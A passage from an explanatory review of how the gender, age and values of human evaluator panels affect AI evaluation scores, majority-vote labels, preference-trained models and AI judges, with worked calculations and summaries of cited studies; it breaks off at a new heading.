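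Some of this movement must be due to chance, because many lower-ranked models had nearly identical scores and could easily swap places. But chance alone would probably not make the figure for age about twice that for the other traits. The result is good evidence that age matters more than ethnicity or politics for these preferences, but it does not show that age matters more than gender.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow work for Prolific, which sells participant recruitment and so benefits if AI developers believe they need large, carefully selected panels. This does not make the results wrong, and the team released its data so others can check them. But the finding would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in recruitment replicated it.

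Prolific already lets researchers select participants by gender, as the DIVE team did, so the company may be able to add gender to the HUMAINE analysis without recruiting anyone new.

### Are the gaps larger for harm than for quality?

Some evidence suggests that gender gaps are larger in ratings of harm than in ratings of quality, but there is too little to establish this. To make the results easier to compare, the table reports them all as the chance that a randomly chosen woman is stricter than a randomly chosen man, meaning that she gives a higher harm score or a lower quality score.

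| Judgement | Chance that the woman is stricter |
|---|---|
| Harm of generated images to oneself | 55% |
| Harm of generated images to others | 52% |
| Quality of synthetic speech | About 52% |
| Safety of chatbot replies | Too uncertain to give a useful figure |
| Choice between two summaries | Not comparable, but almost no overall gap |
| Preference between chatbots | Not tested |

The figure for speech is an estimate from the published averages and standard deviations. It assumes the ratings follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of a five-point scale.

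Women and men differed most in their own reactions to harmful images, by about 0.18 of a standard deviation. They differed by 0.09 in their ratings of speech quality, and by only about 0.07 in how harmful they thought the images would be to others. The size of the gap therefore depended as much on the wording of the question as on whether people were rating harm or quality.

The 59% for racist posts is not directly comparable, because averaging each person's ratings of several posts reduces random variation and makes a gap of the same size easier to see.

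The type of material may also explain part of the difference. The image and chatbot studies used prompts designed to provoke problematic output, whereas the speech and summary studies used ordinary output. In HUMAINE, where people talked about topics they chose, 65% of comparisons on trust and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10% of those on the overall winner. Even if women are stricter about harm, the difference may rarely show up in ratings of ordinary conversations.

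A better test would ask the same women and men to rate the same outputs for both harm and quality. HUMAINE comes closest, because each participant compared two models on several qualities, including safety. If Prolific can link those answers to participants' gender, it could directly compare the gender gaps on safety and the other qualities. However, the many ties would make a gender difference on safety hard to detect.

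## How far does an unbalanced panel move a result?

If the gap between women's and men's ratings is similar to those measured for speech and images, a panel that is 80% men would move an average rating by less than a tenth of a point. A majority vote is more sensitive, because a modest change in the panel can reverse the result for an item on which people are almost evenly split. But gender explains little of the disagreement between people, and a panel with equal numbers of women and men can still differ from the public in ways that matter more.

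### How far does an average move?

Let m be men's share of a panel's ratings, and p their share of the target population, meaning the people whose views the score should reflect. If men's average rating is M and women's is W, the panel's average is mM + (1 − m)W and the population's is pM + (1 − p)W. Subtracting the population's average from the panel's gives the composition effect:

shift = (m − p) × (M − W)

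The shift is the panel's excess of men multiplied by the rating gap. It is zero if the panel has the same gender mix as the population, or if women and men give the same average rating.

In the speech data from Ren and colleagues, men rated clips 0.102 points higher than women did on a five-point scale. If the target population has equal numbers of women and men and the panel is 80% men, the shift is 0.3 × 0.102, or 0.031 points. For the same target population, the table applies the formula to this gap and to the 0.21 gap in harm ratings of AI-generated images, where women gave the higher scores.

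| Men's share of the ratings | Shift in speech quality (1 to 5) | Shift in image harm (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 23%, as on a panel that was 77% women | −0.028 | +0.057 |
| 57%, as on one Mechanical Turk task | +0.007 | −0.015 |
| 75%, as in a typical computer science department | +0.026 | −0.053 |
| 80% | +0.031 | −0.063 |
| 100% | +0.051 | −0.105 |

Even an all-male panel moves the average by only half the gap, because half of the target population is male. A shift this small can still matter if a developer uses a fixed limit. Suppose a company rejects any image generator with an average harm score above 1. A generator that scores 1.05 with a balanced panel would fail, but with an all-male panel it would score about 0.95 and pass.

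### Can the shift change a ranking?

If one panel rates two systems, each system's average shifts by (m − p) times its own rating gap. Equal gaps cancel out, so the difference between the systems changes only if their gaps differ:

change in the difference = (m − p) × (gap for system A − gap for system B)

The speech gap varied with quality, from 0.167 for the worst clips to 0.030 for the best. An 80% male panel would therefore shrink the difference between the scores of a very bad system and a very good one by 0.3 × (0.167 − 0.030), or 0.041. That cannot reverse their order, because clips in those two groups are at least two points apart. For the two middle groups, with gaps of 0.124 and 0.097, the difference would shrink by only 0.008.

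A reversal is more likely when two systems have similar averages but appeal to different people. Suppose men give system A an average of 3.4 and women give it 2.8, while system B gets 3.1 from men and 3.2 from women. With a balanced panel, B wins by 3.15 to 3.10. With a panel of 80% men, A wins by 3.28 to 3.12.

Gaps could differ in this way if only one of the two chatbots used gendered insults. In a dataset of toxicity ratings, Maurer and colleagues found signs that women rate comments containing slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men do, although gender had no clear effect across all comments.

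*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compares language models on marketing tasks, is a rare case of a paper that ranks models separately for men and women. DeepSeek Chat came first in men's 6,860 responses and DeepSeek Reasoner in women's 3,871. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second in both groups. Men supplied 64% of the responses, so a combined ranking would lean towards their choice.

However, the different winners could easily be due to chance. Women's scores for their top two models were only 0.02 apart, compared with 0.49 between their best and worst models. If the women's responses had been divided equally among 15 models, each score would have a margin of error of about 0.17. The 128 responses from non-binary people gave scores as extreme as 0.85 and −0.85, which the paper attributes to the small sample.

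The evidence is stronger for age. In the chatbot ranking by Petrova and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, but a panel of young Americans would have put a Mistral model ahead of it.

When several systems compete, a very small change in the panel can change the outcome. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example with three models. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1. Within each group, every preference is held by 80% to 20%. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 beats both others. If they cast 49%, model 3 beats model 1, and no model beats both others. The same arithmetic would apply to women and men, but only if they disagreed this strongly about particular systems.

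### Do more ratings solve the problem?

A panel's average also varies by chance. The typical size of this variation, the standard error, is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of the number of independent ratings. In the speech data the standard deviation was about 1.2, so 100 independent ratings give a standard error of about 0.12, roughly four times the 0.031 shift from an 80% male panel. A team with so few ratings would usually gain more from recruiting extra evaluators than from balancing the panel by gender.

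The standard error falls to 0.031, the same size as the shift, with about 1,500 independent ratings. With 15,000 ratings, the standard error is 0.010, but the shift is still 0.031. More ratings from the same kind of panel don't remove the shift, because they only make the estimate of that panel's opinion more precise. The usual margin of error covers only chance. With 15,000 ratings, it would be about 0.02 either side of the average, a range that misses the population's true average if the panel is 80% men.

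These figures are too optimistic if each person gives many ratings. Maurer and colleagues measured this effect in 13,036 offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments. The standard error of the gender gap was 0.020 when they treated every rating as independent, and 0.072 when they gave each person an individual baseline. The 13,036 ratings therefore estimated the gender gap only as precisely as about 1,000 independent ratings would. If repeated ratings had the same effect in a speech study, it would need about 19,000 ratings instead of 1,500.

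### Why can a majority vote magnify a gap?

Suppose 45% of men and 60% of women would flag a chatbot's reply as offensive. Three annotators label it, and the majority decides. If all three annotators have the same probability p of flagging the reply, the chance that at least two do is 3p² − 2p³. Mixed groups need a slightly longer calculation.

| Annotators | Chance that the majority flags the reply |
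|---|---|
| Three men | 43% |
| Two men and one woman | 50% |
| One man and two women | 58% |
| Three women | 65% |

Individual women and men differ by 15 percentage points, but groups of three women and three men differ by 22.

Larger panels magnify the difference further. On a very large panel with equal numbers of women and men, 52.5% of people would flag the reply, so the majority label is "offensive". With 80% men, the share falls by only 4.5 points, to 48%, but the majority label becomes "not offensive". The label changes when men reach two-thirds of the panel.

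With 101 annotators, the chance that a majority votes "offensive" is about 69% if half the panel are men and 34% if 80% are men. With 1,001 annotators, the chances are about 94% and 10%. Adding annotators doesn't change how far an unbalanced panel shifts an average, but it makes a close majority vote depend more on the panel's make-up.

A majority vote can also hide a gap. If 10% of men and 25% of women would flag a reply, a large panel will label it "not offensive" whatever its gender mix, because even on an all-female panel most members wouldn't flag it. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a critique of how researchers collect labels, notes that discarding minority views in this way can move the result further from the population's average. In this example, a balanced panel's average would correctly show that 17.5% of people object, while the majority label records no objection.

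The number of labels that change therefore depends on how many items divide people almost evenly. In the simulation with AI-generated images, which used a cut-off instead of a vote, at most 42 of 1,000 images changed label.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, reports a larger effect from research in which a model predicts how individual annotators would vote and the user chooses a "jury" of annotators whose votes count. Changing the make-up of the jury altered 14% of toxicity verdicts. The juries differed in more than gender, so the 14% does not measure the effect of gender alone.

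The review also states that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. The claim about men is doubtful for most panels with published gender figures, because those panels are about half women and men can't consistently outvote them. The claim is more plausible for ethnicity, since *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* cites evidence that combined labels agree disproportionately with White annotators.

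*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) tested the claim about gender on a large dataset of sentiment labels. Women and men agreed with the majority label about equally often, with no significant difference. But the panel had almost equal numbers of women and men, so the result is weak evidence about a panel that is 80% men.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how different demographic groups judge safety and compared these models with a model of the majority vote. Most groups had rules that flagged items the majority had labelled safe. This is good evidence that majority votes discard information, but weaker evidence that demographics are the reason, because any small group, even one chosen at random, will disagree with the majority about some items. The models' rules could only make an item count as less safe, so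 the method was also better at detecting a group's strictness than its leniency.

### How much of the disagreement does gender explain?

A common way to measure a trait's importance is the share of variance it explains, where variance is the standard deviation squared. In the speech data, the total variance was about 1.44. If half of the listeners are women, each gender's average lies 0.051 from the overall average, which contributes a variance of 0.051², or 0.0026. Gender therefore explains about 0.2% of the variance. It explains about 2.6% for ratings of how offensive racist posts are, which show one of the widest gender gaps found so far.

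Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured the combined effect of everything ten datasets recorded about their annotators. All the datasets included basic demographics, and some also included attitudes and habits such as media use. The regression had a term for each text.

| Judgement | Variance explained by all recorded traits together |
|---|---|
| Toxicity (with attitudes and habits) | 10.6% |
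| Social acceptability | 9.7% |
| Irony | 9.1% |
| Sentiment (with attitudes) | 3.6% |
| Offensiveness | 2.9% |
| Politeness | 1.4% |
| Vote in the 2012 US presidential election (with attitudes and habits) | 71.9% |

The lowest figure, 0.5%, came from a second dataset on social acceptability. Differences between the texts explained much more of the variance than the annotators' traits did, up to about 70%. Neither explained the remaining 25% to 70%. The election figure shows that the method can detect a strong relationship.

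Gender is only one of the recorded traits, so it probably accounts for much less than these totals. However, the regression did not test combinations of traits, so it would miss a gender gap that ran in opposite directions in different ethnic groups.

Chance can also make traits look more informative than they are, especially when a study has few annotators. Maurer and colleagues reproduced an analysis of the offensiveness data that compares 16 demographic categories with reference groups. Sixteen traits assigned at random to the data's 262 annotators would explain about 6% of the differences between people by chance.

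### Can a real gap fail to predict individuals?

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) examined whether annotators' demographics help a program predict their individual labels. It used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people, an average of about 22 each.

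Their basic program had a shared part that read the comment and a separate part for each annotator that learned their habits. The researchers then added a part for each gender. As a control, they shuffled annotators between the gender groups, which kept the program equally complex but made the groups meaningless. They repeated the experiment with age, education and sexual orientation.

| Annotators | Basic program | With real gender groups | With shuffled groups |
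|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

The scores measure accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments with equal weight, and 100 is perfect. Real gender groups did not produce a significant improvement over the basic program or the shuffled groups, and neither did the other three traits. (The difference between the two rows does not show that men are easier to predict, because women and men mostly labelled different comments.)

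The basic program already had each person's labels for other comments, so gender added little information. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can still help when nothing else is known about a person.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 labels for five tasks, including rating offensiveness, politeness and the safety of chatbot replies. When the model predicted the labels of people who weren't in its training data, adding their gender, age, race and education gave a negligible improvement over the text alone. Demographics did help with annotators in the training data, but mainly those with an unusual combination of traits, because the combination helped the model identify the individual.

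These results are consistent with a gender gap in ratings. A blind guess about whether a person's rating is above or below the midpoint of all ratings is right 50% of the time. If ratings follow a bell curve, knowing the person's gender raises this to about 52% for speech quality and about 56% for racist posts. Gender helps so little because ratings vary much more between individuals than between the average man and woman. When a large panel's ratings are averaged, the individual differences mostly cancel out but the gap remains. The 0.102 gap in speech quality ratings therefore shifts the average of a large, 80% male panel by a predictable 0.031 relative to a balanced one.

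A person's past ratings and values are more informative than their demographics. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of each person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. These descriptions predicted the person's other ratings better than a full set of demographics in every dataset that allowed a firm comparison, except a survey of political opinions. For chatbot safety, sorting people into two groups by their values kept 60% of the useful information in their past ratings. A gender-balanced panel could therefore still be badly unbalanced in the values that drive its judgements.

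### Do the evaluators resemble the public?

The composition formula assumes that the men on the panel rate like men in the target population, and the women like women in it. If they don't, the full shift has two more terms:

shift = (m − p) × (M − W) + m × (panel men's average − M) + (1 − m) × (panel women's average − W)

Suppose a laboratory asks its computing students to rate synthetic speech, and students of both genders score it 0.2 higher than the public would. If 80% of the students are men, the total shift is 0.231. Recruiting equal numbers of women and men would remove only 0.031 of that shift, and reweighting the ratings by gender would remove no more.

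Computing students may well judge AI systems differently from the public. They are mostly young, and younger people tend to prefer different chatbots than older people do. They also know more about how AI systems work, and may like them more. Women who study computing may resemble their male classmates more than they resemble women in general, in which case adding more of these women to a panel would change the result very little.

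In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that attitudes to AI matter even when a task has correct answers. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation.

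People with a more favourable view of AI overlooked more of the errors and were less accurate overall. Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than demographics did. Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who probably view AI more favourably than most people, may miss errors when they evaluate systems themselves. The participants were crowdworkers, so the experiment did not test this directly. It also did not show that attitudes caused the difference in accuracy.

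Men in the experiment were significantly more accurate than women and less likely to reject a correct figure. On this task, a mostly male panel drawn from the same crowdworkers would have made slightly fewer mistakes than a balanced one, while a panel of AI enthusiasts of either gender would probably have made more.

Even panels with nearly identical demographics can produce different results. Maurer and colleagues randomly split 4,309 annotators into two halves with similar mixes of gender, age, country and other traits, and analysed each group's toxicity ratings of the same comments. Only about half of the patterns they found appeared in both groups. Some of the mismatch must be due to chance, since each group had fewer ratings than the full panel. Still, a second panel with the same gender balance might not reproduce the first one's results.

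## Do rating differences carry over into trained models and AI judges?

Rating differences can carry over into trained models, but the measured effect is small. When researchers trained the same language models on women's ratings and on men's, the models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made more than twice as much difference. It is less clear how gender affects AI judges, the language models that now score other models' output in place of people. Studies have reached conflicting results on whether AI judges' ratings are closer to women's or to men's, and researchers often compare them with ratings from very few people.

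### How does a rating change a model?

Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to give answer A or answer B to a question. Men prefer A 70% of the time and women prefer it 40% of the time. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

loss = −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected))

Here s is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability when training began, and σ converts any number into a probability. The loss falls when s for the preferred answer rises relative to s for the rejected one.

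If a share p of the judgements favours A, the average loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of A against B by p/(1 − p). A panel with equal numbers of women and men favours A 55% of the time, so the trained chatbot gives A 55% of the time. With a panel of 80% men, both figures are 64%. Up to this point, the chatbot's answers still reflect women's preference for B.

Other common choices can erase this difference. Most versions of the method include a setting, β, that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Developers often set β to about 0.1, which raises the change in odds to the tenth power. In theory, the balanced panel's 55% then becomes 88%, and the mostly male panel's 64% becomes 99.7%. Real training pushes the model towards these values but may stop well short of them. If the developer also makes the chatbot always give its most probable answer, users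 get A every time with either panel, even though 60% of women's judgements favour B.

A majority vote taken before training can erase women's preferences from the data. Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability can also erase a minority view, though less obviously. Xu and Jurgens describe methods that assume every item has one true label and estimate how often each annotator gets it wrong. If a woman regularly disagrees with a mostly male panel, such a method may treat her as unreliable and give her labels less weight.

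Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a similar weakness, because it usually uses a single reward model to represent everyone's preferences. Ali and colleagues cite research on preference collapse, an extreme outcome in which minority preferences have no effect on the trained model. They also cite a comparison of 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries, in which the models' preferences varied much less than the people's.

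### Did men rate the responses 18% less toxic?

The most direct evidence on gender comes from Ali and colleagues, whose 1,095 participants gave 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761 prompt–response pairs. The researchers report that men rated the responses "18% less toxic" than women did.

This figure is a difference in odds, not in average toxicity ratings. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For the analysis, Ali and colleagues merged the five possible answers to whether a response was toxic into three: disagree, neutral and agree. In their supplement, they report an odds ratio of 0.821 for men compared with women, which means a man's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 17.9% lower than a similar woman's.

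The odds ratio for men relative to women is 0.821, so if a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that a response is toxic, a similar man has a 45% chance. If her chance is 20%, his is 17%.

The result is statistically significant (p = 0.002) in a regression that includes a term for the rater. It implies that a randomly chosen woman would be stricter than a randomly chosen man about 53% of the time, close to the figures for synthetic speech (52%) and for people's own reactions to harmful images (55%).

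The same people also rated the responses for gender stereotypes, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness (whether the model recognises and considers the user's feelings). Men's odds of seeing stereotypes were 21% lower than women's. Ratings of the other three qualities did not differ significantly by gender.

This supports the idea that women and men differ more about harm than about quality, and it is better evidence than a comparison of separate studies with different raters. But it is not conclusive, because men were also slightly more generous about helpfulness, with odds 7% higher than women's, and the difference between that gap and the toxicity gap is small enough to be due to chance.

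### Training models on women's and men's ratings

Ali and colleagues then tested whether the gap carries over into trained models. They trained two copies of each of seven language models, one on women's toxicity ratings and the other on an equal number of men's. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the copies' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. Answers from the copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on average (p = 0.002), with a margin of error of about 0.02. The two sets of copies did not differ detectably in emotional awareness.

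The table compares this with the effects of technical choices in the same project.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation instead of a method that gives each answer a numerical reward | 0.139 |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| A five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no scale | 0.044 |
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |

The last row compares an all-female panel with an all-male one, but few real choices are between panels that different. If the effect is proportional to the share of men, moving from a balanced panel to one with 80% men would raise the toxicity score by only about 0.01.

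Some of the 0.084 for majority voting is probably due to random tie-breaking rather than to outvoting a consistent minority. With about three ratings per response on a five-point scale, often no answer had a majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. That would explain why majority voting reduced toxicity by 0.158, hardly more than the 0.146 from picking one rater's answer at random.

Keeping only the responses with unanimous ratings worked worst, with a reduction of 0.039. But only about 15% of responses, roughly 260, met that condition, so the result may be due to a shortage of training examples.

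Ali and colleagues made similar comparisons for ethnicity and politics. White participants were less likely than Black participants to call a response emotionally aware, and liberals were less likely than conservatives. In both cases, models trained on the stricter group's ratings scored higher for emotional awareness, by 0.046 for White compared with Black participants and 0.049 for liberals compared with conservatives.

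This pattern is puzzling because a group that rates every answer more strictly should still prefer the same answer in each pair. The groups may disagree about which answers are better. Strictness may also have affected the pairs when the researchers created them from single ratings. For example, if they rejected every response that a rater called toxic, a stricter group would reject more responses. Ali and colleagues define the preferred answer as the one with the higher rating on the quality in question, but do not explain in detail how they matched answers. The 0.035 could therefore come from a difference in taste, strictness, or both.

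### How far does the training result generalise?

The p-value of 0.002 accounts for variation between the seven models, but all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings. A different sample of women and men might produce a larger gap, or none. A useful control would be to split the raters into two random groups, train a copy of each model on each group's ratings, and see how often the copies differ by at least 0.035. Ali and colleagues report no such control.

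The study also used unusual material. The researchers chose prompts with gender-related keywords from collections that test for bias and harm. They generated the responses with an "uncensored" model, which lacks the usual safety filtering, and sometimes told it to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. One response describes Australian women as aggressive and stupid. Women and men may well disagree more about text like this than about an ordinary chatbot's advice on cooking or spreadsheets.

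The seven trained models were also uncensored and small, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Leading commercial models have usually had extensive safety training before release, so a few thousand extra ratings might change them much less. But companies use far more ratings than this study did, and a consistent gap in a very large dataset could have more influence. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

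Two human experts assessed 50 responses to validate GPT-4o mini as a judge, and they agreed with its scores 85% of the time on average. With so few responses, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. More importantly, the result shows only that the models trained on women's ratings were less toxic by GPT-4o mini's standard. If that standard is closer to women's than to men's, those models had an advantage. Having a gender-balanced panel rate the trained models' answers would show whether both women and men find them less toxic.

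By comparison, Ren and colleagues trained a speech-quality predictor on both women's and men's ratings, and it was almost equally good at predicting which clips each group thought were better. Together, the two projects suggest that a model can pick up a difference between women and men if developers train it on only one group's ratings, but that training on a mixed panel's ratings need not give it one gender's preferences.

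### Do women build less biased systems?

Programmers can also influence a system without rating anything. In *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 machine learning engineers each built a program to predict people's maths performance from the kind of information on a job application. Around 80% were taking an intensive university course, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Women made up 29% of the engineers.

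The researchers knew how the people had done on a standardised maths test, so they could measure each program's errors on 20,000 new cases. They also gave the programs pairs of applicants identical except for gender, to see whether the predictions changed.

The engineers were randomly assigned to four groups. One group received training data from an unrepresentative sample of people, as often happens in practice, and another received data from a representative sample. The other two received the unrepresentative data along with either a reminder that algorithms can be biased or the same reminder and a short guide to correcting unrepresentative samples.

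Flawed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers putting in more effort when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it and ended up with worse programs than those who had received only the reminder.

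Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women's programs were less biased than men's. This counts against the idea that hiring more women would by itself make AI systems fairer, but it does not rule out a modest difference, because the study included only about 115 women, spread over four groups. The researchers also could not assign gender at random, so differences in experience or training might have hidden an effect.

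The study also found that programs written by different men tended to make similar errors, while the errors of a man's program and a woman's were uncorrelated. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions therefore cancelled more of the error than averaging two men's, which is another reason to value mixed teams.

For example, suppose every program's errors have a variance of 1. If two programs' errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging their predictions reduces the variance to 0.7. For a mixed pair with uncorrelated errors, it falls to 0.5, even though the individual programs are no better.

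The same could be true of evaluators when a task has a correct answer. A mixed panel might catch more factual errors than an all-male one, even if women and men are equally accurate on average. But Cowgill and colleagues studied programmers, so researchers would need to measure evaluators' errors to know whether they follow the same pattern.

### How do researchers check AI judges?

Researchers usually validate an AI judge by comparing its ratings with people's on a small sample, then use it to rate everything else. A project with thousands of ratings may therefore include only a few dozen human ratings, but its credibility depends on them.

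These checks can be small. In *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026), three annotators checked a model's labels on 60 samples. For *MME-Safety* (2026), a test of how safely models handle images and text, 35 annotators labelled 20 samples each, and the researchers compared the annotators' majority votes with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

*AICompanionBench* (2026), which covers unsafe conversations with AI companions, relied on one annotator to label the conversations. The researchers compared these labels with the combined predictions of six models. The annotator then revised the labels using the predictions as a reference, and the researchers treated the revised labels as the truth. Any later agreement between AI judges and these labels is partly circular, because the models' predictions influenced the labels.

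In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) tested whether rewriting could make climate messages for different audiences, such as women and men, more alike in tone. AI judges rated how much the two messages in each pair differed. As a check, one person rated 160 pairs without knowing how they had been produced, and the correlations with the judges' ratings were only 0.21 to 0.35. Islam calls this check exploratory, bases no main claim on it, and writes that a single annotator cannot establish reliability.

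| Project | People who checked the AI judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AICompanionBench* | 1 annotator | Agreement score of 0.59 before the labels changed |
| Islam | 1 annotator, 160 pairs | Correlations of 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Ali and colleagues | 2 experts, 50 responses | 85% agreement |
| *When Personas Become Harmful* | 3 annotators, 60 samples | 89% agreement |
| *MME-Safety* | 35 annotators, 20 samples each | 92% to 94% agreement |

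These results can't be ranked because the tasks differ in difficulty and use different measures. High overall agreement can also hide low agreement on some types of response. In *When Personas Become Harmful*, agreement fell to 76% for safe responses that a model wrote while playing a persona, and individual annotators ranged from 67% to 87%, but there were only 15 such responses.

A check with one annotator cannot compare women with men. With three annotators, as in the panels that labelled misogyny and sexism in Arabic, a gender difference would be impossible to separate from personal habits. Even 35 would be too few to detect gaps as modest as those in the larger studies.

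AI judges can also disagree with each other. Islam used models from two developers, and they gave the same rating 25% to 69% of the time, depending on the question. One gave higher ratings on every question, by up to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3. Rewriting the messages changed ratings by only about 0.01 to 0.03, so comparing one judge's score for the original messages with the other's score for the rewritten ones would have been meaningless. But when each judge rated both versions, the two mostly agreed on which was better. As with human panels, a difference in strictness cancels out when the same judge rates everything.

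### Can an AI judge pass the check and still ignore women?

Rating differences can carry over into trained models and AI judges if the human panel is mostly male. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can replace a human annotator. For each item, it draws three human labels at random, then measures how well people agree across all the items. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and measures agreement again. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. The model passes if we can be confident that it does not increase disagreement by more than 10%.

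This test favors models that agree with the panel, so the result depends on who is on the panel. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views, in ratios from 9:1 to 5:5. A model that followed the larger group usually passed. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the groups were very unequal in size, even if it made fewer mistakes by that group's standard than the annotators made by their own groups' standards.

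If women and men disagreed as strongly as the simulated groups, a panel with nine men and one woman would reject an AI judge that represented women's views perfectly. The measured gaps between women and men are much smaller, so the simulation shows a flaw in the method more than a likely result.

Omar and colleagues also tried the test on real data, the chatbot safety ratings from Aroyo and colleagues. Four models passed when the researchers combined everyone's ratings: Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. All four also passed when the test used only the 61 men's ratings and when it used only the 62 women's.

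When the researchers required the models to pass in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and ethnicity, only Gemma did. The other three narrowly failed among the 22 Latinx raters, which a check by gender alone would have missed.

Passing among both women and men is reassuring, but the test was easy to pass. People agreed little about these conversations, with an agreement score of 0.20 overall, 0.21 among men and 0.18 among women. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where the score is at least 0.2. They also let each model use whichever of several prompts worked best, which made passing easier. A model that passes with both groups is close enough to each, but it may still be closer to one than the other.

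### Are models' ratings closer to women's or to men's?

The most thorough comparison, *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024), found no consistent answer. It collected about 220,000 human labels from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech, then had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash label the same posts, using the same wording that the human annotators had seen.

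In four of the five datasets, both models' labels correlated more strongly with women's average labels than with men's, while in the fifth they correlated more strongly with men's. However, the differences were not robust across datasets. In POPQUORN, the Reddit comments that Pei and Jurgens collected, the difference changed direction depending on which labels the researchers sampled.

A second analysis of the same labels, by Alipour and colleagues, found a small difference in the opposite direction. Models chose exactly the same label as an individual annotator slightly more often when the annotator was a man, even after the researchers adjusted for features such as how much people disagreed about the post. If a model matched a man 60% of the time, it would match a similar woman about 59% of the time.

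The two results can both be true because correlation measures whether a model places posts in the same order as a group does, while exact matching measures whether it gives the same number. A model could rank posts more like women do but use the scale more like men do. The gap of one percentage point is also too small to matter much in practice, and its p-value is probably too low because the regression has no term for individual annotators.

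Annotators' gender and ethnicity, together with the dataset a post came from, explained very little of the agreement between models and people, with a score of 0.015 on a measure where 1 is a perfect explanation. The score rose to 0.213 after adding the post's difficulty, the annotator's strictness, how typical the annotator was of their group, and the label itself. Both models' labels were closer to White annotators' labels than to Black annotators' in every dataset with both groups, the only demographic difference that was this consistent.

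Earlier studies contradicted each other, according to Alipour and colleagues. In POPQUORN, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that models' ratings were closest to those of White people and women, while Schäfer and colleagues (2024) found that newer models' ratings were not particularly close to women's. Movva and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with people who had rated chatbot safety and found no clear demographic pattern. The newer models that Omar and colleagues tested on the same ratings also show no obvious gender pattern.

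If the true difference is close to zero, disagreements like these would be expected, because small differences in the choice of posts, annotators or statistical method would be enough to change which gender's ratings a model appears closer to. It is also possible that some models really are closer to women's ratings and others to men's. To find out, researchers would need to test many models on the same posts, with large numbers of women and men rating each post.

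### Can a model answer as a woman or as a man?

The evidence so far suggests that developers cannot get a balanced panel of women and men without recruiting anyone, by asking one copy of a model to rate a joke "as a woman" and another "as a man". Alipour and colleagues cite preliminary results from several teams showing that adding demographic details to the prompt does not bring a model's labels closer to those of the people described.

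*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) compared labels from a model given eight invented identities with those of eight human annotators who had judged abuse in conversations with chatbots. Seven annotators' labels resembled, to varying degrees, those of the same persona, Olivia, a White British woman. The eighth annotator's labels were closer to those of Sophia, also a White woman. None of the annotators' labels resembled those of the other six personas.

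The result shows that eight personas are not equivalent to eight people. Programs that the researchers trained on the personas' labels also did worse when tested on human labels. This is not evidence that the model is good at imitating women, because the researchers did not know who the individual annotators were, and some of the people who resembled Olivia may have been men.

A persona prompt gives a model little information about how a person would judge a text. Hu and Collier found that annotators' recorded traits explained little of the variation in their judgements. Even when Orlikowski and colleagues trained a model to use demographics, its predictions about new people hardly improved.

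A persona that perfectly reproduced the average woman's rating would still not be a substitute for a panel of women. In the study by Ali and colleagues, women agreed only modestly with each other about toxicity. Ten copies of a model playing the average woman would probably agree far more, and so hide most of that disagreement.

A model could also exaggerate the difference between women and men, because it learned from text full of stereotypes. A proper test would give the model and a large human panel the same items, then compare the gap between the model's female and male personas with the gap between real women and men. The two gaps should be the same size and appear on the same items. A model that rates every joke one point more offensive "as a woman" would fail, even if the women on the panel were slightly stricter on average.

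### Who writes the principles?

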